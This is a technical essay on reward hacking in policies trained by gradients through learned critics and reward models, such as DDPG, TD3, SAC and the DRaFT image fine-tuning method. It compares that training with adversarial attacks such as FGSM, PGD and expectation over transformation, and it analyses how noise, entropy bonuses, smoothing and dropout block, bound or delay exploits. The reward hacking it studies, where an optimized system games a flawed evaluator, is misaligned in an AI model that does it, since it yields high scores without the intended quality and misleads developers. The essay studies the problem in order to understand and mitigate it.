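# Reward hacking by gradients through a learned evaluator: where the comparison with adversarial examples breaks down

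## Training a policy through a learned evaluator, and why it resembles an adversarial attack

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The risk looks especially acute in a training method where one neural network scores the outputs of another. Developers calculate how the score would change if each number in an output changed slightly, then adjust the second network so that its outputs change in the direction that raises the score. Researchers who attack image classifiers do nearly the same calculation to find how a classifier's error depends on each pixel of a photograph, then change the pixels slightly until the classifier fails. The result is an adversarial example, an input optimized, usually within a small distance limit, to make a fixed model err. Training against a learned score could similarly produce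 outputs that fool the scorer, but whether it does depends on features of practical training that attacks on classifiers usually lack.

### Policies, critics and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, or state. A robot's policy might map joint angles to motor torques. An image model is also a policy, since it maps a text prompt and random noise to a picture. A policy can therefore be seen as a generator, a function from input and noise to output.

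Most methods aim to maximize the return, a sum of present and future rewards $R_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. A critic is a network $\hat Q(s,a)$ that predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained a critic by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the target $r+\gamma\hat Q'(s',a')$, where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. A slowly updated copy of the policy chooses the next action $a'$, and a slowly updated copy of the critic, $\hat Q'$, estimates its value.

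Developers use a reward model when no program can calculate the reward directly, as a simulator can for the distance a robot has walked. To reward attractive pictures, for example, they collect human judgements, fit a network to them and use its output as the reward. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained image generators using several such networks as rewards. One was Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), which was trained on data from people choosing the better of two images for the same prompt. Another, the LAION aesthetic predictor, rates images from 1 to 10.

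Critics and reward models are both evaluators, meaning learned, differentiable functions that score a policy's output, but they make different kinds of errors. A critic can be wrong about returns, which anyone with the simulator can measure by running the policy and adding up the rewards. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, did this for two simulated legged robots. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes and found that the critic clearly overestimated. Lillicrap and colleagues had found that estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, but their method could still learn good policies on the harder tasks.

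Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that the overestimation follows from the training itself. Take a policy and imagine two small updates of equal length, one along the gradient of the learned critic and one along the gradient of the true value. If the steps are small enough, the learned critic rates the first result at least as high as the second, because the first update climbed the critic most steeply. The true values stand in the opposite order. Suppose also that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the policy that the true gradient would have produced. Then

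$$\hat Q(\text{learned step})\ \ge\ \hat Q(\text{true step})\ \ge\ Q(\text{true step})\ \ge\ Q(\text{learned step}),$$

and the critic overrates the policy that training actually produced. The excess from one update may be tiny. Fujimoto and colleagues worried about a feedback loop in which a bad action gets a high estimate, the policy takes it more often, and the error builds up over many updates.

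A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want, and running the policy for longer does not reveal its errors. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "true reward" for the vague goals of image training, such as more beautiful pictures with better composition. Nobody can write these goals down as a loss function, so developers optimize a proxy. Only further human judgement can show where the proxy fails. Experiments often replace that judgement with a second reward model, which has errors of its own.

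The two errors can also accumulate. In one variant of their method, Clark and colleagues trained a critic to predict the score that a reward model would give the finished image. Even a perfect critic would reproduce every mistake in the reward model.

### The pathwise gradient

Suppose the policy is deterministic, so that a network with weights $\theta$ turns each state into exactly one action $a=\mu_\theta(s)$. The chain rule then gives a direction in which to change the weights:

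$$\nabla_\theta J\ \approx\ \mathbb E_s\!\left[\nabla_a\hat Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\ \nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\right].$$

$J$ is the expected return. The factor $\nabla_a\hat Q$ measures how the evaluator's score changes with each component of the action, and $\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta$ measures how each component changes with each policy weight. Their product gives the effect of each weight on the score.

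Many policies are random, and a change of variables extends the formula to them. One writes the action as a deterministic function of the state and a separate noise variable, $a=\pi_\theta(s,\epsilon)$. For a Gaussian policy this could be $a=m_\theta(s)+\sigma_\theta(s)\,\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. With the noise outside the network, the action is differentiable in the weights again:

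$$\nabla_\theta J\ \approx\ \mathbb E_{s,\epsilon}\!\left[\nabla_a\hat Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s,\epsilon)}\ \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,\epsilon)\right].$$

Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, call this the pathwise policy gradient, and the name also fits the deterministic case. They point out that using a learned $\hat Q$ in place of the true value function biases the estimate. Taking more samples does not remove this bias, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong function's slope more precise.

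The main alternative is the score-function gradient, $\mathbb E[Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]$, which REINFORCE and PPO use. It raises the probability of sampled actions that scored well, and it needs only the score's value, not its slope. Its updates are noisier. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Voelcker and colleagues found markedly less variance in pathwise updates, though these needed either the true objective or an accurate learned substitute. Clark and colleagues' pathwise method maximized the aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times faster than a score-function method. When both methods maximize the same fixed reward model, though, they share an optimum. Without the evaluator's gradient, the search for an exploit is slower and noisier, but it can still find outputs whose scores far exceed their true reward.

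Pathwise training is a standard tool in robot control. Lillicrap and colleagues used their method, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), on more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same hyperparameters. Fujimoto and colleagues modified it into TD3. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses the version for stochastic policies. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains that this is convenient because the critic is a neural network and can be differentiated, and that doing so lowers the variance of the gradient estimate. Language models are mostly not trained this way. Text consists of discrete tokens, and a choice among tokens has no ordinary derivative, so developers have usually used score-function methods to fine-tune on rewards.

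Image generators don't have this obstacle, because a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many differentiable steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), direct gradients from a differentiable reward model are the most common form of reward-based fine-tuning for diffusion models, and developers have also applied the technique to video. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) applies it to the recent image models SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base.

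Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), is the simplest form of this procedure. Each update draws a prompt and some starting noise, runs 50 denoising steps and scores the finished image. It then backpropagates the score's gradient through the reward model and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. (The printed listing subtracts the gradient, apparently by mistake, since the text describes gradient ascent.) To save memory, DRaFT uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank addition to them.

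Backpropagating through all 50 steps worked poorly because the gradients exploded. Backpropagating through only the last $K$ steps worked better. On the HPSv2 benchmark, the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored 0.2695. Full backpropagation raised this to 0.3033, and backpropagation through the last step alone raised it to 0.3467.

Clark and colleagues show that DRaFT is close to DDPG, although it has a reward model and no critic. Denoising is a deterministic policy if the state is the partly denoised image, the prompt and the step number, and the action is the network's noise prediction.

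### The attack and the update, line by line

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier with weights $w$ and loss $L$, the attacker computes

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(w,x,y)\big).$$

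Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 caused one type of network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A stronger attack repeats the step. In projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the standard first-order attack, the attacker takes steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one moves the image back to the nearest point of an allowed set around the original:

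$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(w,x^t,y))\big).$$

$S$ is the set of permitted changes, for instance all those that alter each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ is the projection onto $S$.

| Stage | Projected gradient attack | Pathwise policy update |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A natural image, or a random point near it | The policy's current output for a state or prompt |
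| Differentiate | The classifier's loss, in the pixels | The evaluator's score, in the output |
| Move | The pixels themselves, by the sign of the gradient | The policy's weights, by the gradient times the output's sensitivity to them |
| Restrict | Project back into the allowed set | No restriction in the basic method |
| Repeat | Same image, same classifier | New states and noise; in actor-critic methods, an updated critic |

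The two procedures coincide in the "differentiate" row. Both differentiate a trained network with respect to its input to find a direction of increase. Policy training then changes that input, which is the policy's output, by updating the policy's weights. Let $g$ be the evaluator's gradient with respect to the policy's output, and let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. A small update of size $\eta$ on a single state changes the output by about $\eta AA^{\top}g$. If every output had its own freely adjustable weights, $AA^{\top}$ would be the identity matrix and the output would move by $\eta g$, which is a PGD step without the sign function and the projection. In a real network the same weights serve every state, so the outputs cannot all move independently, and they may barely move in some directions.

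Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples suggests that the likeness should worry developers most when the evaluator has many inputs. Take a linear scorer with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the score by $\varepsilon mn$, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. With $\varepsilon=0.007$, the score shifts by about $0.05m$ for an action of seven numbers, enough to describe the joints of a robot arm. For a 512-by-512 colour image, which has 786,432 numbers, it shifts by about $5{,}500m$. Weights tend to be smaller when a network has more inputs, which narrows the difference, but a gradient can still produce far more of this kind of error in an image reward model than in a small robot's critic.

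The differences are in the rows on restriction and repetition. The classifier stays fixed during a PGD attack. The attacker also works on one image at a time, so the change it finds does not have to work on thousands of others.

Adversarial attacks also involve some randomness and stopping. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image and ran each attempt until the loss levelled off. But the randomness affects only where the search begins. The attacker keeps the exact image found at the end, whereas a random policy draws fresh noise each time it acts. The attacker also stops only because there is nothing more to gain, not to protect the classifier.

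The distance limit is the most important difference between the two cases, and it weakens the analogy. The evaluator's score is the true reward plus an error, $\hat Q=R+e$, so its gradient is $\nabla R+\nabla e$. An attacker chooses $S$ so that every permitted image looks the same to a person. The correct label is therefore the same throughout $S$, and anything the attacker gains comes from the classifier's mistakes. A policy without a distance limit can produce outputs with a higher true reward, and the $\nabla R$ part of its gradient may point towards them.

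After Clark and colleagues trained an image generator on a weighted mix of three reward models, its images almost always matched the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", compared with less than half the time for the original model. When they trained on the aesthetic predictor alone, the images improved at first and then collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring picture. A developer cannot tell from a rising score which of these is happening.

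### When the evaluator is a classifier

Clark and colleagues also ran an experiment that directly resembles an adversarial attack on an image classifier. They replaced the reward model with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, and kept the fine-tuning procedure the same. The prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, but the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to "cat" (the negative cross-entropy to that class).

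Attackers use the same quantity. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the targeted version of FGSM, in which the attacker picks a wrong class and takes a step to lower the loss for that class. When that loss is the cross-entropy, lowering it is the same operation as raising DRaFT's reward, and the two gradients at the pixels are identical.

The fine-tuned generator produced animals with cat-like textures that mostly kept their original shapes. A person would still recognize the mouse as a mouse, though an odd one, while the training aimed to make the classifier label it a cat. Clark and colleagues took the result as a sign that the classifier relies more on texture than shape, as earlier research on ImageNet classifiers had reported. The reward did not depend on the prompt, so a generator that drew cats would also have scored well, but the gradient led to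 altered fur instead.

This evidence is limited because Clark and colleagues show sample images for three prompts and one target class, with no success rate. The changes are also easy to see, unlike those of a classic attack, because nothing held the images within a small distance of their starting points. Still, the experiment establishes that the likeness can be exact, since an unmodified reward fine-tuning procedure works as an attack on a classifier when the classifier's output is used as the reward.

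Researchers who train on ordinary reward models describe something similar. In *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that directly maximizing a reward can produce adversarial samples, and they compare reward-hacked images to attacks on the reward model. They picture each reward model as a landscape where some peaks correspond to good images and others to artifacts. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes the general problem as optimization amplifying a reward model's errors until a high score no longer means a real improvement.

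### Blocking, bounding and delaying an exploit

An exploit is an output, or a region of outputs, whose evaluator score is far above its true reward. A feature of training blocks an exploit if the optimum of training does not use the exploit. The feature bounds the exploit if the optimum uses it only to a limited extent. The feature delays the exploit if the optimum is unchanged and training only takes longer to get there.

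For example, suppose the policy's output is a number $x$ between 0 and 10, starting at 0. The true reward is $x$ up to 1 and $2-x$ above that, so it peaks at $x=1$. The evaluator was trained only on outputs between 0 and 1. It is perfectly accurate there and continues the same straight line beyond, so its score is $x$ everywhere. With steps of 0.01, gradient ascent reaches the best output, $x=1$, after 100 updates. The score's gradient is the same there as everywhere else, so the updates continue in the same direction. The score keeps rising while the true reward falls, a phase called overoptimization. After 1,000 updates, the policy is at $x=10$, with a score of 10 and a true reward of $-8$.

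If the generator cannot produce any number above 1, the optimum is $x=1$, and this limit blocks the exploit. If the objective instead includes a penalty of $x^2/4$ for moving away from the starting point, training maximizes $x-x^2/4$ and settles at $x=2$. The evaluator's score there is 2 and the true reward is 0, so the penalty bounds the exploit without blocking it. Doubling the penalty to $x^2/2$ happens to put the optimum exactly at 1. Doubling it again stops the policy at $x=0.5$, short of the best output. Whether a penalty blocks the exploit or only bounds it can therefore depend on the penalty's strength, and a developer who does not know the true reward cannot determine the right strength from the evaluator.

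Halving the step size, by contrast, only delays the policy, which needs 2,000 updates instead of 1,000 and still ends at 10. Using several reward models together may have a similar effect in practice. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), summarizing earlier studies, reports that such ensembles can slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. Delay is still useful, since training runs are finite and a slower approach leaves more time to notice that the outputs are getting worse.

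Some measures are harder to classify. *LeapAlign* (2026), a method for fine-tuning image generators, replaces the raw reward with the loss $\max(0,\lambda-r)$, whose gradient is zero once the reward $r$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$ in the example, a policy that climbs from 0 stops at $x=2$. Every output from 2 to 10 has zero loss, so the result depends on the training path as well as on the optimum.

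Practical training differs from the textbook attack in five ways that make this test necessary. Policies sample their outputs at random, so they cannot place an output exactly where the evaluator errs most. Training penalizes a policy for moving far from a reference model, usually the pretrained one. Developers refit the evaluator to fresh data while the policy learns. The generator's architecture and trainable weights limit the outputs it can produce. Developers also often stop training well before the score levels off.

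## Random actions and noisy evaluators

A policy with random actions produces a spread of outputs around its current point, so training maximizes the evaluator's average score over that spread. If an exploit is much narrower than the spread, most samples miss it and it adds little to the average, while a broad exploit adds nearly as much as it would without noise. Many algorithms let the policy learn its own noise level, so training can remove this protection against narrow exploits by reducing the noise.

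### How noise changes the evaluator's errors

Hold the state fixed and let the action be a single number, $a=m+s\epsilon$, where $m$ is the mean, $s$ is the width of the noise and $\epsilon$ is a standard normal variable. The pathwise gradient of this policy climbs

$$J(m,s)=\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[\hat Q(m+s\epsilon)\big].$$

Suppose the evaluator's error is a wave, $e(a)=A\sin(ka)$. Its peaks have height $A$ and width $\pi/k$, so a larger $k$ means narrower exploits. Expanding the sine gives

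$$\mathbb E[A\sin(km+ks\epsilon)]=A\sin(km)\,\mathbb E[\cos(ks\epsilon)]+A\cos(km)\,\mathbb E[\sin(ks\epsilon)].$$

The last term is zero, because $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ are equally likely and their sines cancel. For a standard normal variable, $\mathbb E[\cos(t\epsilon)]=e^{-t^2/2}$, so the average error is

$$A\,e^{-k^2s^2/2}\,\sin(km).$$

The peaks stay where they were, but noise multiplies their height by $e^{-k^2s^2/2}$. With $s=0.3$, an error with $k=10$ keeps about 1% of its height and an error with $k=1$ keeps about 96%. The slopes shrink by the same factors, so the narrow error hardly moves the policy's mean, while the broad one moves it almost as much as it would without noise. With $s=0.05$, the $k=10$ error keeps about 88% of its height.

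Sine waves of different $k$ can add up to an error of almost any shape, and the noise acts on each wave separately. Noise does not reduce an error that rises in a straight line, because the samples above the mean and those below it cancel exactly. This matters for evaluators with many inputs, such as the linear image scorer in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, where a tiny deliberate shift in every input adds up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size would not lower the average gain from that shift. For a 512-by-512 colour image whose weights all have the same size, the noise would typically change the score by only about 1/900 as much as the deliberate shift, because most of its contributions cancel.

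Noise also flattens the true reward. If a task needs a precise action, a policy with wide noise can't collect the full reward even when its mean is exactly right. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) describes this trade-off for policy gradients in general: randomness makes the objective smoother and easier to climb, but moves it further from the original problem. The paper connects this to the heat equation, under which sharp temperature differences fade faster than gradual ones. In suitable units, the equation multiplies a wave's amplitude by $e^{-k^2s^2/2}$ after a time of $s^2/2$. The smoothing therefore flattens a peak in the true reward as much as an equally sharp peak in the error.

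### When training can shrink the noise

So far $s$ has been fixed. Now suppose that the policy's mean sits on a peak of the error, where $\sin(km)=1$, and that training can also change $s$. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s}=-A\,k^2 s\,e^{-k^2s^2/2},$$

which is negative for every positive $s$. Gradient ascent makes the policy less random, which restores the exploit's height and, at first, strengthens the incentive to narrow further. For $k=10$, the pull is about 18 times stronger at $s=0.1$ than at $s=0.3$. Without some other term in the objective, learned noise only delays this exploit, because the optimum is a policy with no noise at all, sitting on the peak.

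The same thing happens on peaks of any shape. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) proved that the derivative of the averaged value with respect to the noise variance is half its second derivative with respect to the action. The second derivative is negative on a peak, so the policy narrows there, and positive in a valley, where the policy widens.

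They also ran a small experiment that shows both effects. The reward had two bumps of different heights, and the policy started on the lower one. DDPG updated its mean using the critic's slope at a single point, and it stayed near the lower bump even though its exploration had found the higher one. Their method, Smoothie, learned the averaged value directly. Its noise shrank at first, grew as the mean crossed the valley between the bumps, and fell to nearly zero at the top of the higher one. The higher bump was real reward, but if it had been an error in the evaluator, the same updates would have moved the policy onto it and then removed the noise.

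Developers often prevent this collapse with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. The entropy of a Gaussian is $\log s$ plus a constant, so the objective on the peak becomes

$$J(s)=A\,e^{-k^2s^2/2}+c\log s,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Writing $u=k^2s^2$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s}=\frac1s\left(c-A\,u\,e^{-u/2}\right).$$

The width stops changing only where $A\,u\,e^{-u/2}=c$. As $u$ grows from zero, $u\,e^{-u/2}$ rises to a maximum of $2/e\approx0.74$ at $u=2$ and then falls back towards zero. If $c$ exceeds $2A/e$, the derivative is positive at every width, so the policy keeps spreading. If $c$ is smaller, there are two solutions. The narrower width is stable. The wider one is unstable, so a policy just below it shrinks to the stable width and a policy just above it spreads without limit.

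For example, with $k=10$ and $c=0.1A$, the stable width is about 0.032, where the exploit keeps 95% of its height, and the tipping point is about 0.30. A weak bonus therefore makes almost no difference once the policy has narrowed. Even just below the threshold at which the bonus pushes the policy off the peak altogether, the stable width is $\sqrt2/k$ and the exploit still keeps $1/e$ of its height, or 37%.

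The threshold $2A/e$ does not depend on $k$, so an entropy bonus treats narrow and broad peaks of the same height alike, whereas fixed noise removes narrow errors and leaves broad ones. A peak of the same height and shape in the true reward would also be lost at the same value of $c$. A developer who wants to remove exploits this way therefore has to know how tall they are compared with the honest rewards.

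This result assumes a one-dimensional action, an evaluator that never changes, a flat true reward and a mean that is already on the peak. It also assumes that actions are unbounded, so $\log s$ can grow without limit and a wide enough policy always has a higher objective than the narrow one. Real actions are bounded. In the example with $c=0.1A$, a wide policy would need a width of about 430 to match the narrow one's objective, so if actions run from $-1$ to $1$, the narrow exploit is the best available choice.

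Many algorithms adjust $c$ automatically. Voelcker and colleagues set a minimum entropy and raise $c$ whenever the policy's entropy falls below it, to keep the policy from becoming deterministic too early. This comes closer to holding $s$ constant, so the filtering of narrow errors lasts throughout training. But the minimum applies to the average entropy over states, so a policy could still narrow sharply in a few states with large exploits if it acts more randomly elsewhere.

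### Randomized smoothing and attacks that survive it

Researchers who defend image classifiers have used the same averaging on purpose. In randomized smoothing, a defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. With two classes and noise of width $\sigma$, if one class wins a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies, no change to the image smaller than

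$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The size of a change here is its Euclidean length over all pixel values, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.977$, the safe radius is 0.5. The noise is much larger than the changes it guards against, since on a 224-by-224 colour image its typical length would be about 97.

On ImageNet, 49% of test images were correctly classified and provably safe within a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, this fell to 12%. The larger radius needed noise with $\sigma=1$, which reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

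When a policy samples its actions, its score is an average of the evaluator's scores rather than a count of votes. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) calls this averaging soft smoothing and extends the guarantee to it. Cohen and colleagues cite a related result for any evaluator with scores between 0 and 1: the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$, where $\hat h$ is the averaged score, is at most $1/\sigma$. Moving the policy's mean by one noise width ($\sigma$) can therefore raise an average score of 0.5 to at most 0.84, whatever errors the evaluator makes. The noise limits how fast the score can rise with distance but doesn't cap it, so moving the mean by three widths could raise the score to 0.999.

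The guarantee therefore protects against an attacker with a distance limit, but protects little when policy training has no such limit. If the policy learns its own noise, the optimizer also chooses $\sigma$, whereas in randomized smoothing the defender chooses it.

The proof also shows that the hardest case for smoothing is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier, so there is always a successful attack just beyond the safe radius. Noise also left linear error unchanged in the calculation for policies.

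Later research has extended randomized smoothing and found more of its limits. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions that combine smoothing with adversarial training or certify policies in reinforcement learning, as well as several negative results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still ranked randomized smoothing as the leading certified defence for changes measured by Euclidean length. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the guarantee to errors. It measures an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius around the adversarial image within which the classifier provably keeps making the same mistake.

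Attackers can also optimize for randomness directly. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a small rotation or a change in lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with expectation over transformation. Their attack maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big],$$

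where $x'$ is the altered image, $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants, $t$ is a random transformation and $d$ measures the visible difference from the original. Each step samples new transformations and differentiates through them. If the transformation only adds Gaussian noise and $\lambda$ is zero, this is the objective $J(m,s)$ with a fixed width, a mean of $x'$ and the classifier's log-probability as the evaluator. A policy trained on a fixed evaluator with fixed noise is therefore already running this attack, except that it has no penalty for visible changes.

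Athalye and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, brightness changes, shifts and Gaussian noise. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's target class 96.4% of the time and the correct class 0.9%. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

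These attacks generally had to change the image more when the range of transformations was wider. This fits the calculation for sine waves, where noise removes the narrow errors and the attacker has to look for broad ones. Broad errors are harder to exploit when visible changes are limited, but a policy without such a limit doesn't have that difficulty.

Expectation over transformation later became a standard test for defences that rely on randomness. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) includes it among its tests and notes that researchers have found it the stronger attack when a classifier randomly transforms its inputs.

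### Evidence from robot control

The developers of TD3 had narrow errors in mind when they added noise to their algorithm. Fujimoto and colleagues worried that a deterministic policy could overfit to narrow peaks in the critic's estimate. Their remedy, target policy smoothing, changes the target the critic learns from to

$$y=r+\gamma\,\hat Q'\big(s',\mu'(s')+\epsilon\big),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathcal N(0,0.2),-0.5,0.5\big),$$

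where $\mu'$ is the slowly updated copy of the policy. (They also take the smaller of two critics' estimates.) The noise teaches the critic that similar actions should have similar values. Ignoring the clipping, noise of width 0.2 would reduce a $k=10$ error in $\hat Q'$ to about 14% of its height before it reached the new target. A $k=1$ error would keep 98%.

Target policy smoothing in TD3 adds noise only when computing the critic's targets. The policy update still follows the critic's slope at one exact action. Smoothing therefore makes it harder for a narrow error to spread from one state's estimate to another's, but the policy can still exploit any narrow peak in the current critic.

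Fujimoto and colleagues measured its effect by adding it alone to a retuned version of DDPG and by removing it from the full algorithm. The figures are average returns over 10 trials.

| Task | Retuned DDPG | With smoothing added | Full TD3 | TD3 without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,401 | 9,023 | 9,533 | 8,988 |
| Hopper | 1,062 | 908 | 3,305 | 2,393 |
| Walker2d | 2,362 | 2,961 | 4,565 | 4,034 |
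| Ant | 564 | 872 | 4,185 | 4,155 |

Removing the smoothing reduced the return by 28% on Hopper, 12% on Walker2d, 6% on HalfCheetah and almost nothing on Ant. Adding only the smoothing raised the return on Ant by about half but slightly lowered it on Hopper. TD3's return on Ant fell to 850 without its second critic, so narrow peaks were probably not the main problem there. The experiment measured returns, not the width of the critic's errors, so it can't show directly how many exploits the noise removed.

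Soft actor-critic matches the calculation more closely because it samples its actions during policy updates and adds an entropy bonus. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compares it with a deterministic variant on a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions. Results varied much less across the five runs of the random version than across the five deterministic runs. This supports the claim that randomness stabilizes training, although the deterministic variant also differed in a few other details.

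Even with random actions, the critic still needed correction. Haarnoja and colleagues trained two critics and used the smaller estimate to reduce overestimation. A single critic was enough to learn the humanoid task, but two made training significantly faster, especially on harder tasks. Some of the overestimation evidently remains after averaging over actions, as one would expect if the errors are broad.

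The method was also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions. The threshold $2A/e$ may explain this. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the height of the critic's errors by roughly 10, so a bonus that used to keep the policy off a peak may no longer be large enough.

For the final evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues switched the noise off and used the policy's mean action, which generally gave higher returns. Switching the noise off after training doesn't bring narrow exploits back the way learning to shrink it does, because the mean no longer changes. So developers can use noise to filter out narrow exploits during training and still deploy a precise policy.

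Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, treats the two sources of noise separately. The method, STAC, uses a single critic that predicts both a mean value $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for its one-step target. Part of this spread comes from the environment and part from the policy, which keeps changing and keeps finding the critic's errors. If the critic's predicted distribution has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the overestimation from one update is at most

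$$\frac{\gamma}{2\tilde\alpha}\;\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}\sigma^2(s',a')\Big].$$

The number $\tilde\alpha$ is at least as large as the entropy coefficient, and is smaller when the policy exploits the critic more fully. Doubling $\tilde\alpha$ halves the limit, while doubling the critic's standard deviation quadruples it. The limit rises with noise in the critic because a noisier critic produces more accidental high values, and it falls with randomness in the actions because a more random policy is less able to choose those values.

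STAC counters this by replacing $\mu$ with $\mu-\beta\sigma$ in both the critic's targets and the policy's updates. Özalp varied $\beta$ while keeping the actor random. On the humanoid, the final score rose from 5,624 with $\beta=0$ to 8,407 with $\beta=0.125$. On Hopper, it rose from 1,132 with $\beta=0$ to 3,364 with $\beta=0.5$. The critic's estimates tended to be too high on these tasks when $\beta$ was too small, so random actions alone did not prevent overestimation. But on HalfCheetah, the score was highest with $\beta=0$, at 14,490, and fell to 7,603 with $\beta=0.5$, which made the critic's estimates too low. The best $\beta$ differed so much between tasks that Özalp calls this the method's main bottleneck.

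STAC also uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each evaluation. Özalp found broadly similar overestimation with and without dropout, except on Hopper, where training failed to converge without dropout in the critic. Dropout mainly made training more stable, while most of the reduction in overestimation came from the deliberate pessimism.

### Dropout in an image reward model

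Clark and colleagues applied much stronger dropout to the LAION aesthetic predictor, the reward model that had caused their image generator to collapse into near copies of one picture. They hoped that randomness in the evaluator would keep the images diverse. Even with a dropout rate of 0.95, which switches off 95% of the affected units each time, the generator collapsed.

If the score is a weighted sum of features, dropout only delays the exploit. In its usual form, dropout scales up the surviving features to compensate for the missing ones. Each feature survives with probability 0.05 and then counts 20 times as much, so the average score is exactly the original score. The gradient becomes much noisier but on average points in the same direction. In a network with several layers, the average can change, but the gradient will still push the generator toward images that score too highly under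 most of the random subnetworks. The result covers a single reward model, and the evidence consists of sample images, so it doesn't rule out that dropout helps against narrower errors elsewhere.

Training could also easily remove the generator's randomness. Clark and colleagues used a sampler that draws random starting noise and adds none afterwards, so the prompt and starting noise fully determine each image. In the calculation above, the noise is added after the policy chooses its mean, and the policy can reduce it only by lowering $s$. Here the noise passes through the network, which can learn to map almost every starting point to the same image. This collapse corresponds to $s$ shrinking to zero, and the basic training objective has no entropy bonus to discourage it. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every denoising step gave similar results in their experiments.

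Averaging over noise can even help the optimizer, because it makes the gradient estimate more reliable without making the reward model more accurate. In DRaFT-LV, a variant of the method, Clark and colleagues added small amounts of noise to each finished image, denoised it again and combined the resulting reward gradients. With two noisy copies per image, training was about twice as fast as with backpropagation through the last step alone and reached a higher HPSv2 score (0.3536 compared with 0.3467).

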